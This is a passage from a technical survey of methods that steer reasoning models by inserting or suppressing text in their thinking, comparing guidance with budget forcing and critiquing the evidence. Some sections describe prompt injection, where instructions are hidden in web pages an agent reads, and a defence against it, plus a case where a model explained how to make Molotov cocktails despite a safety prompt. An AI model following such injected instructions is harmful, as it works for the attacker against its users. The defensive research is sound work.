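| R1-Llama-70B | 34.2% | 52.8% | 50.4% | 65.8% |

On R1-Qwen-32B, the inserted sentence raised robustness from 34.8% to 50.2% without a reminder in the prompt, and from 46.2% to 66.4% with one. As on IFEval, the sentence alone wasn't reliably better than the reminder alone. The two scored the same on R1-Qwen-14B, and the sentence scored 4.8 points lower on QwQ-32B. But adding the sentence to the reminder raised every model's robustness, by 3.4 to 20.2 points.

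A model could score well on robustness by being worse at following instructions in general. This is probably why the smallest Qwen model is the most robust with a plain prompt, since Tong Wu and colleagues suspect that it often just fails to carry out the stray request. The intervention doesn't seem to work this way. With no stray request present, it changed the quality of the main task, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, by at most 0.73 points for the four Qwen-based models and 1.5 for the Llama ones. When the same request appeared in the task block, where the model should follow it, R1-Qwen-32B did so 91.6% of the time, compared with 92.8% without the intervention.

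Even at 66.4%, the best setup carried out about a third of the stray requests, which were harmless questions not designed to get past a defence.

### Asking for less thinking

An inserted sentence can also shorten the thinking without cutting it off. On 500 competition maths problems, Tong Wu and colleagues began the model's thinking with a sentence saying it should solve the problem "without thinking too much". R1-Qwen-32B's average thinking fell from 3,101 tokens to 2,388, and its accuracy from 90.8% to 90.0%. Adding a similar request to the prompt reduced the thinking to 1,891 tokens, 39% below the original average, with 89.6% accuracy. The inserted sentence alone barely shortened QwQ-32B's thinking, from 3,926 tokens to 3,781.

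### Do models attend more to their own thinking?

As mentioned earlier, Tong Wu and colleagues explain the method's advantage by attention, which during the thinking goes mostly to earlier thinking and not to the prompt. In each layer, the model gives every earlier token $j$ a score $s_j$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The attention maps offered as evidence cover a single question, put to R1-Qwen-14B, about how people made Molotov cocktails. The model explained how when the prompt included "You are a safe assistant," but refused when its thinking began with "I am a safe assistant." In the final layer, attention from later thinking was low for the sentence in the prompt and considerably higher for the one in the thinking.

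The two chains had very different lengths, which makes their attention weights hard to compare. The weights always sum to 1, so a longer text leaves less for each token. If all tokens scored equally, a six-token sentence would get 6% of the attention in a text of 100 tokens and 0.6% in a text of 1,000. The refusal took a few sentences, while the harmful answer came after many paragraphs of thinking. Some of the difference in attention could therefore be a result of the refusal rather than a cause of it.

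Attention in the final layer is also hard to interpret. By then, the model has passed information between tokens many times, so a thinking token may already carry the content of the prompt. A model that attends to its thinking might therefore be using the prompt indirectly.

Attention maps show which tokens the model drew on at one point in the calculation, but not what would have happened if it had drawn on others. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different attention patterns could give equivalent predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention predicts an input's importance only noisily. Both papers tested far smaller networks than today's models, but in larger models too, attention to a token doesn't by itself show that the token influenced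 the output.

Some broader evidence supports this explanation. The idea that prompts have less influence as text accumulates is older than reasoning models. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) found that attention to the system prompt in one part of LLaMA2-7B dropped sharply with each new turn of a conversation. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that 13 of 14 models got worse at IFEval when prompted to reason step by step. Llama3-8B-Instruct, for example, fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. A typical failure was adding commas when told not to use any.

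Li and colleagues then measured the average attention that a small Qwen model gave to the words of the rule while it wrote its answer. Call this $\bar\beta$. The drop caused by reasoning is

$$\Delta\beta = \bar\beta_{\text{without reasoning}} - \bar\beta_{\text{with reasoning}}$$

The drop was positive in most cases, which the extra length alone would cause. But it was larger when reasoning had made the model break a rule than when reasoning had helped, and the length of the reasoning had no meaningful correlation with success. Length is a less likely explanation for these results, though the evidence is still only correlational.

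Other experiments change the thinking and observe the effect. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that small changes to the activations of reasoning tokens could flip the answers of R1-distilled models, and *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) got similar results by injecting text into the thinking of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen models. These results show that the thinking affects the answer, but not that an instruction has more effect there than in the prompt. The second and third columns of scores in the tables above test that directly, and they show an average advantage for the thinking of 1.0 points on IFEval and 1.8 on SEP. Attention may explain this advantage, but the advantage is quite small on these tests.

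There is also reason to doubt that models break rules because they lose track of them. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered overall accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but it had opposite effects on two kinds of rules. Compliance rose by 5.3 points on rules that need counting or planning, such as a word limit, and fell by 8.5 points on rules about exact form, such as a ban on commas. Much of that fall came from changes in answer length, and among pairs of answers with similar lengths it was around 2 points.

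For each chain, Senthil Kumar also scored the relevance of the passage most relevant to the rule. For exact-form rules, this score barely predicted whether the answer complied. Failures scored slightly higher than successes, but a cruder measure of similarity gave the opposite sign, so the direction is uncertain. Senthil Kumar then recorded activations while the model read the prompt with thinking off, and copied them into the run with thinking on. This repaired 32% to 58% of the exact-form failures on average, depending on the model's size. Some of these failures therefore seem to start before the model writes any thinking.

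Inserting a sentence that states a rule guarantees that the rule appears in the model's thinking. If a model already mentions a rule against commas in its thinking and still uses one, inserting another mention probably won't help much.

### Steering the direction of the reasoning

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Steer Reasoning Direction by Thinking Intervention?*, had a more ambitious aim. Their Reasoning Direction Steering is supposed to make a model's reasoning match the user's own way of thinking. They describe each step of reasoning as a move from a starting state $p_s$ to an end state $p_e$, and call the pair $(p_s, p_e)$ the direction. A steering instruction keeps the start and changes the end:

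$$e = \big(\,(p_s, p_e),\ (p_s, p_e^*)\,\big)$$

The goal is to maximise $P(Y^* \mid X, e)$, the probability of the answer $Y^*$ that follows from the new step, given the question $X$ and the instruction $e$.

The experiments tested something narrower than a user's way of thinking. The questions came from MQuAKE-3K, a benchmark that requires chaining several facts, and the interventions were false facts. For example, one question is who heads the government of the country the Volvo 850 comes from. The model would normally go from Volvo to Sweden to Ulf Kristersson. The intervention inserts the claim that Volvo comes from Italy, so the right answer becomes Giorgia Meloni. This measures whether a model will accept a false premise and reason from it, which is useful for correcting outdated knowledge but provides little evidence about reasoning style.

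Zhang and colleagues varied where they inserted the fact and how they worded it. They inserted it either at a fixed stage, such as after the first sentence or before the last paragraph, or once the relevant entity, here Volvo, came up in the thinking. For the wording, they used the bare fact, a first-person template written to sound like the model, or the model's own rephrasing.

A run succeeded if the response contained the new answer and not the old one. The table compares the method with adding the fact to the prompt, and with adding both the fact and worked examples. For the prompt with examples, the table shows the result for the number of examples that worked best.

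| Model | Fact in the prompt | Fact plus worked examples | Fact in the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 55.8% | 63.6% | 76.0% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 67.1% | 78.4% | 84.7% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 76.5% | 82.5% | 83.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 72.7% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.8% | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.4% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3% | 80.4% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.5% | 79.1% | 77.7% |

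Zhang and colleagues report average improvements of 9.4% for the R1 models and 1.9% for Qwen3, which appear to be relative gains over the prompt with worked examples. In percentage points, the averages are about 6.7 for the three R1 models and 1.5 for the first three Qwen3 models, while Qwen3-30B-A3B and QwQ-32B both got worse. The method also made the thinking 39% shorter on average than with worked examples, and it beat fine-tuning on 8,730 samples on all four models where they tried both.

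Early insertions generally worked better than late ones, as Tong Wu and colleagues also found. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) offers a possible reason. On most of its tasks, roughly the last fifth of the chain had little or no useful influence on the answer. Changing one fact worked better than changing several at once, and inserting the fact once worked better than inserting it every time the entity came up. The bare fact did much worse than either smoother wording. This fits the earlier evidence from Macar and colleagues that models respond more to text they could plausibly have written.

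Steering worked best on the last fact in the chain, and success approached 90% when the operator supplied every fact. These results are less impressive than they sound because the inserted text contains the final answer in both cases, so the model only has to repeat it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the success on the last fact to a smaller conflict with the model's existing knowledge. Changing a fact in the middle, which requires the model to work out the consequences, was the hardest.

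### Newer models

Five of the six models in the IFEval and SEP tests were R1 distillations, which are unusually bad at following instructions. Li and colleagues found that the distilled Qwen 7B model satisfied 30.9% of IFEval's rules, compared with 63.6% for the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. An inserted reminder therefore had a lot of room to improve the distilled models' results. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either test on models from 2026, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain. IFEval gains were smaller on QwQ-32B and R1-Llama-70B, the two models with the highest starting scores, which suggests that the gain would shrink.

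The closest to a success on later models is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tests it on Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. The defence starts the model's thinking with a promise to list every instruction it needs to follow, rather than telling it to ignore suspicious ones. When the model first tries to stop thinking, the defence replaces the end-of-thinking marker with a sentence that makes it refine the list. The prompt also contains an example list. Ordinary software then traces each listed instruction to its source. If one came from untrusted data, the software warns the user, or masks that passage and runs the model again.

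This cut the success rate of one strong attack on a web-browsing benchmark from 100% to 8.5% on Qwen3-32B and from 72.6% to 10.9% on gpt-oss-20b. These figures are for the whole system, including the tracing and masking, so they don't isolate the effect of the inserted text. Still, they show that newer models continue from inserted text reliably enough to build on.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for sentences like "Some boys play", which people normally take to mean that not all of them do. In 30 of 40 open models, thinking made the model read "some" or "or" more literally. Four attempts to fix this by intervening in the thinking or training it failed to meet standards that Kou and colleagues had set in advance. An instruction in the user's message raised the overall score by 2.3 points on two 8-billion-parameter models, but barely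 helped with "some" and "or". Cutting the thinking off after 128 tokens worked better on those words, raising accuracy from 1.2% to 20.5% on Qwen3-8B.

Developers can also train a model to follow instructions about its reasoning, so no one has to insert them at run time. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) does this by sampling a chain of thought, finding the first place where it breaks the instruction, and training the model only on a correction at that point. This improved compliance while largely preserving the model's other skills.

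## What separates guidance from budget forcing

The intervention function behind Thinking Intervention is general enough to describe budget forcing too. Let $e$ be the end-of-thinking marker, $n$ the number of thinking tokens so far, and $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ the operator's limits. Write $r^-$ for the chain with a final marker removed. Budget forcing is then:

$$\text{intervene}(x, r_{<i}) = \begin{cases} [\,r_{<i},\, e\,] & \text{if } n \ge n_{\max} \text{ and } r_{<i} \text{ does not end with } e \\ [\,r^-,\, \text{“Wait”}\,] & \text{if } n < n_{\min} \text{ and } r_{<i} \text{ ends with } e \\ \text{no intervention} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

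(The s1 experiments set a number of extensions instead of a minimum length, so the software also had to count the "Wait"s.)

The prompt $x$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, and the only features of the chain that matter are its length and whether the model has just tried to stop. Two chains that match on both get the same treatment, even if one has solved its problem and the other went wrong in its first line.

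### Trigger and content

Budget forcing acts when the reasoning reaches a set length or the model tries to stop, and it adds no information about the task. A guided method can instead respond to the task or to something in the reasoning, and it can supply a direction or a fact.

Guidance differs from budget forcing more usefully in what a method supplies than in what triggers it. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* intervened only at the start of the thinking in its main experiments, so its method counts as guidance because of the content of the sentence it inserted. As a rough test, text has task content if it could be right for one problem and wrong for another. "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas" passes this test, unlike "Wait".

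| Method | What triggers it | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing, upper limit | Token count | The end-of-thinking marker |
| Budget forcing, extension | The model tries to stop | "Wait" |
| NoThinking | Start of the thinking | A sentence saying the thinking is finished |
| Budget guidance | Start of each paragraph | A push towards a target length |
| Banning "Wait" and similar words | Every token | Nothing; it removes words |
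| Grammar-constrained reasoning | Every token | A required form for the steps |
| Thinking Intervention | Start of the thinking, or a chosen phrase | An instruction |
| Reasoning Direction Steering | A chosen stage, or the mention of an entity | A fact |
| Rewriting by a helper model | The helper's judgement of the thinking | New reasoning |

### A price, a discount and a tax

A shop cuts a price of 80 by 25% and then adds 10% tax. The customer pays

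$$80 \times (1 - 0.25) \times (1 + 0.10) = 66$$

Suppose a model combines the two percentages first and takes 15% off:

$$80 \times (1 - 0.25 + 0.10) = 68$$

The extra 2 is tax on the 20 that the discount removed.

Under budget forcing, when the model is about to stop at 68, the software replaces the end-of-thinking marker with "Wait". The model might then reread the problem and find its mistake, or it might confirm that 85% of 80 is 68 and stop again. The chance of repair, $p$, in the repair-and-break formula depends entirely on whether this model can find this mistake by itself.

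Suppose the operator instead inserts "The tax applies to the reduced price". The model adds 10% of 60 to 60 and gets 66. The inserted sentence has probably pushed $p$ close to 1.

This example isn't clear evidence that guidance works better, because whoever wrote the note already knew where the mistake was. The customer would in fact pay 68 if the shop taxed the original price (60 plus 8), but the note rules out that reading. A benchmark that compared this note with "Wait" would partly test the person who wrote the note. The Volvo experiments had the same problem, since the inserted fact sometimes contained the final answer.

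Notes differ in how much of the solution they contain. "Check what each percentage applies to" would suit many problems, and someone could write it without seeing this one. "The answer is 66" leaves the model nothing to solve. A gain from the general note is much better evidence for the method than a gain from the note that states the answer.

The operator also needs a good rule for when to insert a specific note. Inserting the same sentence into a problem where the shop taxes the original price could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

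### Is "Wait" really empty?

"Wait" contains no information about prices or taxes, but it is a mild instruction to doubt. When Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the marker, adding "Wait" worked better than adding nothing. The trigger was the same in both cases, so the word seems to matter, though it may help partly by keeping the model out of repetitive loops. In the raspberry example, the model responded to "Wait" much as if it had been told to check.

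A forced stop can also contain a hint. Qwen3's standard stop phrase mentions limited time, so Kou and colleagues also tried ending the thinking with only the end-of-thinking marker. On Qwen3-8B with a cap of 1,024 tokens, removing the phrase changed how often the model took "some" to mean "not all" by 2.6 points, and the equivalent rate for "or" by 3.0 points. The hint had little effect here compared with thinking for that long, which had lowered both rates by more than 20 points.

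An operator can also put a sentence about length into the model's thinking. Zavidnyi and colleagues began the thinking of their untrained Qwen3.5-4B with a statement that it had a budget of 16,000 tokens. The model still used 23,400 on average, and its accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 77.2%. A version trained with this sentence reduced its thinking from 10,600 tokens to 9,300, but its accuracy fell from 65.0% to 59.4%. Inserting the sentence uses the same mechanism as Thinking Intervention, but the sentence contains nothing about the task.

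### Budget guidance

Budget guidance is harder to classify, because it aims only for a target length but changes how the model reasons along the way. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, designed the method to avoid cutting a model off mid-thought. It raises the probability of tokens that tend to lead to short thinking.

Let $B$ be the budget and $L_i$ the number of thinking tokens still to come after token $i$. The model should choose its next token on the condition that it finishes in time. Bayes' rule gives:

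$$p(r_i \mid x, r_{<i},\, L_i \le B-i) \;\propto\; p(r_i \mid x, r_{<i}) \cdot \Pr(L_i \le B-i \mid x, r_{<i}, r_i)$$

The first factor is the model's ordinary probability for the token. The second is the chance of finishing within the budget if the model picks that token.

Suppose a new paragraph could open with "Wait" (probability 0.6) or "So" (0.4), and the chance of finishing in time is 0.2 after "Wait" and 0.8 after "So". The products are 0.12 and 0.32. Rescaled to sum to 1, they become 0.27 and 0.73, so "So" is now the likelier opening. (These numbers are invented.)

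The second factor comes from a small add-on network based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. It takes the main model's activations as input and predicts, for every token in the vocabulary, a distribution over the remaining length. Li and colleagues trained it on reasoning traces for 220,000 maths problems. Training took 15 to 35 hours on eight GPUs and left the main model unchanged. They adjust the probabilities only at the start of each paragraph, which adds 0.6% to the running time of a 7-billion-parameter model.

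The table compares it with budget forcing at similar average lengths. The number of thinking tokens is in brackets.

| Model and test | Full thinking | Budget forcing | Budget guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B, OlympiadBench maths | 56.9% (3,960) | 47.1% (1,844) | 54.2% (1,755) |
| R1-Qwen-32B, OlympiadBench maths | 61.9% (3,435) | 50.7% (1,797) | 57.8% (1,820) |
| Qwen3-8B, OlympiadBench maths | 71.7% (9,424) | 61.6% (3,712) | 65.6% (3,639) |
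| R1-Qwen-7B, GPQA Diamond | 49.1% (5,838) | 39.9% (1,895) | 49.0% (1,704) |
| R1-Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench | 26.9% (3,509) | 28.8% (1,135) | 29.4% (1,138) |

Budget guidance scored higher than budget forcing in all 12 maths comparisons, by 2.2 to 19.3 points, and in all four outside maths, though its lead on coding was tiny. It enforces the budget less strictly than budget forcing does, and up to a quarter of its runs went over.

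Smaller budgets made words such as "wait" and "alternatively" much rarer in the model's output across MATH-500. On one algebra problem with a budget of 300 tokens, the model factored the denominator, read off the answer and finished in 260 tokens. With a budget of 600, it opened with "Okay", interrupted itself with "Hmm" and "Wait", and double-checked a step.

Budget guidance changes how the model reasons but supplies no information about the task. If such a method can beat budget forcing's hard cutoff by several points, another guided method's win over the same cutoff might have nothing to do with its task content.

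The length limiter in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) is a cruder version. It doesn't change the token probabilities until about 95% of the budget is used, then makes a line break and the end-of-thinking marker more likely, and forces them at the limit.

### Grammar-constrained reasoning

A grammar is a set of rules for which strings are allowed. An operator could write one that permits only three labelled lines of thinking, say for the goal, the approach and the edge cases. *The Format Tax* (2026) describes how software enforces such rules: at each step it masks every token that would break the grammar, and the model samples from the rest. Write $G$ for the set of tokens the grammar allows next:

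$$p_G(r_i \mid x, r_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(r_i \mid x, r_{<i}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,r_i \in G\,]$$

Constrained decoding uses a formula similar to the one for budget guidance, but it replaces the chance of finishing in time with a strict yes or no on whether the next token is legal. Because it checks only the next token, the model can follow the rules and still reach a point where every legal continuation is bad.

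*CRANE* (2025) addresses a worse problem, which arises when the grammar permits only valid final answers. The model then has no room to reason before answering, and the paper proves that this limits what the model can compute. *CRANE* adds rules to the grammar that allow reasoning steps before the answer. The paper proves that, for any computer program and any grammar containing its valid outputs, some language model could carry out the program step by step under such an extended grammar. This shows what is possible in principle, but not that a model trained in the usual way would reason well under the extended grammar.

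A grammar can forbid a step that the model needs. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) tested CRANE on maths word problems whose answers are formulas. CRANE's list of permitted operations left out rounding, so the model could not write `round()` and tended to misuse `int()` instead. A method that left the reasoning free and constrained only the final answer did up to 32% better. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) also applies its constraint only after the end-of-thinking marker.

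The rounding example also shows that a grammar can contain task knowledge. A grammar that requires three labelled lines fixes only the form of the thinking, but one that lists the permitted operations also partly determines what a solution looks like.

Marie (2026), in *Reasoning Budgets vs. Structured CoT*, points out that grammars and forced budgets both produce thinking unlike anything the model was trained on, so saving tokens this way may remove whatever made the thinking useful.

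### What a fair comparison needs

Comparisons of guidance and budget forcing should give both methods the same total number of tokens, including any helper model's tokens. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) found that forcing the thinking to end after 512 tokens led to fewer truncated outputs and more readable answers in nine of 12 combinations of model and task. But the forced runs had 2,012 tokens in total, while the unforced runs had 512. The paper acknowledges that its result supports the forced stop combined with the larger token total, not the forced stop alone.

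Matching budget forcing to a method's average length across a whole test isn't ideal, since the method may use more tokens on hard questions while budget forcing spreads them evenly. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) handles this well by giving budget forcing, for each question, the average length that the paper's method used on that question.

Testing at one budget isn't enough. In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models and found that the best model size and prompt style both changed with the length limit.

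Guidance shouldn't be compared only with a hard cutoff, which can be a very weak baseline. In *Broken Chains* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53% with no reasoning and only 17% with its reasoning truncated at a 50% budget, although xAI's Grok held up well under even tighter limits. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) filled the thinking with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", so that the model went straight to writing its solution. The inserted text again contained nothing about the task, and this method beat ordinary thinking with budget forcing at controlled token budgets.

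Finally, a comparison needs a control that inserts neutral text of the same length at the same point. Let $A_0$ be the score with no intervention, $A_{\text{neutral}}$ the score with the neutral text and $A_{\text{note}}$ the score with the real note. Then

$$A_{\text{note}} - A_0 = (A_{\text{neutral}} - A_0) + (A_{\text{note}} - A_{\text{neutral}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of inserting any text, and the second is the effect of what the note says. In the price example, a neutral sentence might be "I should work through this carefully." Another good control is to put the real note in the prompt, and Thinking Intervention beat that control by only one or two points on average.

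Kou and colleagues ran a small experiment with the neutral control. They began each model's thinking with one of three 26-token sentences. One was about what the speaker intends to convey, one asked for careful step-by-step reasoning, and one asked the model to check what the words strictly entail. The table shows how often each model then took "some" to mean "not all".

| Model | No inserted sentence | Careful reasoning (neutral) | Strict logic | Speaker's intention |
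|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 2.6% | 9.0% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.4% | 10.3% | 9.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.3% | 11.5% | 5.1% | 44.9% |

On Qwen3.5-9B, the sentence about intention raised the figure by 43.6 points. The neutral sentence accounts for 10.2 of those points, and the content of the intention sentence accounts for the other 33.4. The result on Qwen3-8B is much less convincing, because the intention sentence's lead over the logic sentence is smaller than the variation between runs. Kou and colleagues had also predicted that the intention sentence would restore at least half of what thinking had removed, but on Qwen3-8B it restored less than half.

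The control is also useful for interpreting side effects. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a separate test of indirect answers fell from 83.5% to 78.2% with the sentence about intention and to 77.5% with the neutral sentence, so the content of the intention sentence probably did not cause the drop.

Even this experiment doesn't remove the confound in the price example. The experimenters knew which reading they hoped to restore, and a sentence about the speaker's intention points towards it.

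### Results at equal budgets

*Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares one long chain with several ways of dividing the same nominal budget. One is voting over three answers. In reflection, the model answers, writes feedback on its answer and revises it. In the summary method, an extra call reads several attempts and combines them into one answer. The table gives accuracy at 24,000 thinking tokens, averaged over the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025.

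| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | R1-Llama-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long chain | 63.3% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 52.2% |
| Vote over three answers | 61.7% | 60.0% | 41.7% | 54.4% |
| Reflection, one round | 63.3% | 58.3% | 31.7% | 51.1% |
| Summary of three attempts | 76.7% | 61.7% | 36.7% | 58.3% |
| Summary of five attempts | 61.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% | 55.0% |

Reflection is the closest of these to guidance because its feedback concerns a particular answer. On average, it did no better than one long chain. Summarising three attempts did best, but most of its lead comes from eight extra problems solved with Qwen3-8B. Scores fluctuate with so few problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B's single-chain score fell from 73.3% at 20,000 tokens to 66.7% at 24,000.

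The budgets may not have been equal in practice either, and the actual token totals are hard to determine. Iacobacci and colleagues count only thinking tokens and describe each budget as a minimum, enforced with "Wait", not as a maximum. In the budget guidance experiments, Qwen3-8B used 13,660 tokens per AIME 2024 problem without a budget, so four calls with a minimum of 6,000 each could have used far more than 24,000 in total. But the same model scored only 46.7% with a budget of 2,000, which suggests that some upper limit did apply.

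Another test in the same paper separates the effect of trying again from the effect of seeing feedback. After Qwen3-8B answered an AIME 2024 problem, an extra call with thinking turned off judged the answer, and the model tried again if the verdict was "incorrect". With a budget of 4,000 tokens, this raised accuracy from 46.7% to 63.3% when the model could see its old answer and the verdict, and to 66.7% when the software deleted both and the model started afresh. The second attempt uses extra tokens, but a single chain of 8,000 tokens scored only 56.7%.

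On these figures, the feedback helped no more than a fresh attempt. But the fresh-attempt results are a little suspicious. Iacobacci and colleagues ran this test at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token, so restarting from the same prompt should have produced much the same answer.

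## Intervening partway through the thinking

Some methods intervene while the model is thinking, unlike the prefills in the main Thinking Intervention experiments. The simplest apply one rule to every token, and the most elaborate stop the model several times so that a person or a second model can read and comment on its work.

### Banning words

NoWait, by Chenlong Wang and colleagues, is the ban on "Wait" mentioned earlier. To decide what to ban, they ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025, split its thinking at the blank lines and picked out the most frequent words. Some of the 17 words on their list clearly signal second thoughts, such as "wait", "hmm" and "double-check", but the list also includes "but", "now", "any" and "other". The software then finds every token in the model's vocabulary that contains a listed word. This matches "WAIT" but would also match "know" and "many", so the researchers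 removed unreasonable matches by hand.

During generation, a model gives each token $v$ a raw score $z_v$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

NoWait sets the logit of every banned token to a large negative number, which makes its probability practically zero. The method doesn't analyse the reasoning, use a helper model or discard drafts, so its token counts include every token generated. The table shows accuracy on three maths competitions before and after the ban, with average token counts in brackets.

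| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% (7,542) → 95.5% (5,267) | 73.3% (14,142) → 71.3% (11,907) | 66.7% (15,240) → 68.0% (10,548) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% (6,366) → 96.0% (4,524) | 70.0% (15,161) → 69.3% (11,185) | 59.3% (16,257) → 62.7% (12,490) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% (6,424) → 96.7% (5,560) | 81.3% (12,720) → 83.3% (10,732) | 66.7% (14,987) → 64.4% (12,930) |

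The paper claims that NoWait shortens thinking by "up to 27%–51%" in five model series. In the table, the savings range from 13% to 31%, and those for Qwen3-32B never exceed 16%. The 51% comes from a single benchmark of Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons about images. Over four image benchmarks, that model used 49% fewer tokens on average and lost 3.4 points of accuracy. The accuracy changes in the table are small given that the tests have only 30 or 40 problems. For example, QwQ-32B's gain on AMC 2023 is less than two problems per run.

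NoWait lowered the scores of Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. These models were distilled, meaning they learned to reason from larger models' output. Scores for Qwen3-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning, held steady. Chenlong Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend on the reflection words to structure their thinking. But Qwen3-32B is also the largest of the four, so size could explain the difference just as well.

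Banning reflection words doesn't stop a model from reflecting. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, banned a longer list of these words on two R1-distilled models and had GPT-5.4-mini classify whether each response still checked its work. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses usually did. While solving a GSM8K problem under the ban, one of the models wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and revised its solution. Asking the models in the prompt to avoid the words was less reliable than banning them, and on one benchmark it made "wait" more frequent.

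### Penalising a change of approach

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, set out to fix a different fault, which they call underthinking. An underthinking model drops a promising approach too early and starts another. Their thought-switching penalty, TIP, makes words such as "alternatively" less likely for a while after each new approach begins:

$$\hat z_v = \begin{cases} z_v - \alpha & \text{if } v \text{ is a switching word and the approach is under } \beta \text{ tokens old} \\ z_v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

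They settled on $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 600$. Subtracting 3 from a logit multiplies the token's weight by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, and the model then rescales everything to sum to 1. Suppose the next token has these (invented) probabilities:

| Next token | Before | Weight after the penalty | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alternatively" | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| "So" | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.57 |
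| "Then" | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.38 |

In general, a switching word with probability $p$ ends up with

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-\alpha}}{1 - p + p\,e^{-\alpha}}$$

A model that would otherwise switch with 99% probability still switches 83% of the time under the penalty. The penalty is therefore gentler than a ban, which would force another word however bad the alternatives were.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Switching words per response |
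|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH-500 problems | 83.1% → 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% → 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Each score averages 32 attempts per problem, which is much better than the usual handful. Accuracy rose in every row, but the largest gain came with the smallest drop in switching, so it isn't clear that less switching caused the gains. TIP uses no helper model, but Yue Wang and colleagues report the spacing between switches and not the total tokens, so it's unclear whether the penalty reduces the total. The settings also affect accuracy. With $\alpha = 3$, accuracy on older AIME problems was 35.2% when the penalty lasted 300 tokens, 39.8% at 600 and 37.1% at 700.

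The case for underthinking rests partly on a striking figure. In over 70% of wrong responses, at least one abandoned approach could supposedly have led to the right answer. Two other models made that judgement, with the right answer in front of them. In a check on approaches with known outcomes, they wrongly approved about 18% of the bad ones. If a response contained ten approaches, all of them bad, and the judges' errors were independent, the chance of at least one false approval would be

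$$1 - 0.82^{10} \approx 0.86$$

So judging only wrong answers could produce a figure like 70%. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also finds premature switching more often in wrong answers and on harder problems, and it likewise pushes the model to explore an approach further. But a hard problem can cause both a wrong answer and frequent switching.

### Choosing the first word of each step

An operator can pick the best word for each step instead of discouraging particular words everywhere. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started from an experiment in which a larger model wrote only the first token of each step and a smaller model wrote the rest. The larger model supplied 2.9% of the tokens, and average accuracy rose by 6.2%.

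Their method, NCoTS, gets a similar effect without running the larger model. It watches for the blank line that ends a step, then tries a fixed set of opening words, such as "Wait", "So" and "Then". Each candidate $o$ gets a score:

$$S(o) = H_{\text{potential}}(o) + \lambda\, H_{\text{progress}}(o)$$

The first term estimates how promising the word is. It comes from a small add-on trained to copy a larger model's preferences among the opening words. The second estimates how far through the solution the model would be after that word. Ling and colleagues trained it on finished chains, labelling token $k$ of a chain of length $L$ with the fraction $k/L$. A word like "Wait" tends to lower the estimate, because more work usually follows it. The software then draws a word with probability proportional to $e^{S(o)/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ more strongly favours the top scorer, and the model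 continues from there.

This table compares the method with NoWait on two R1-distilled models.

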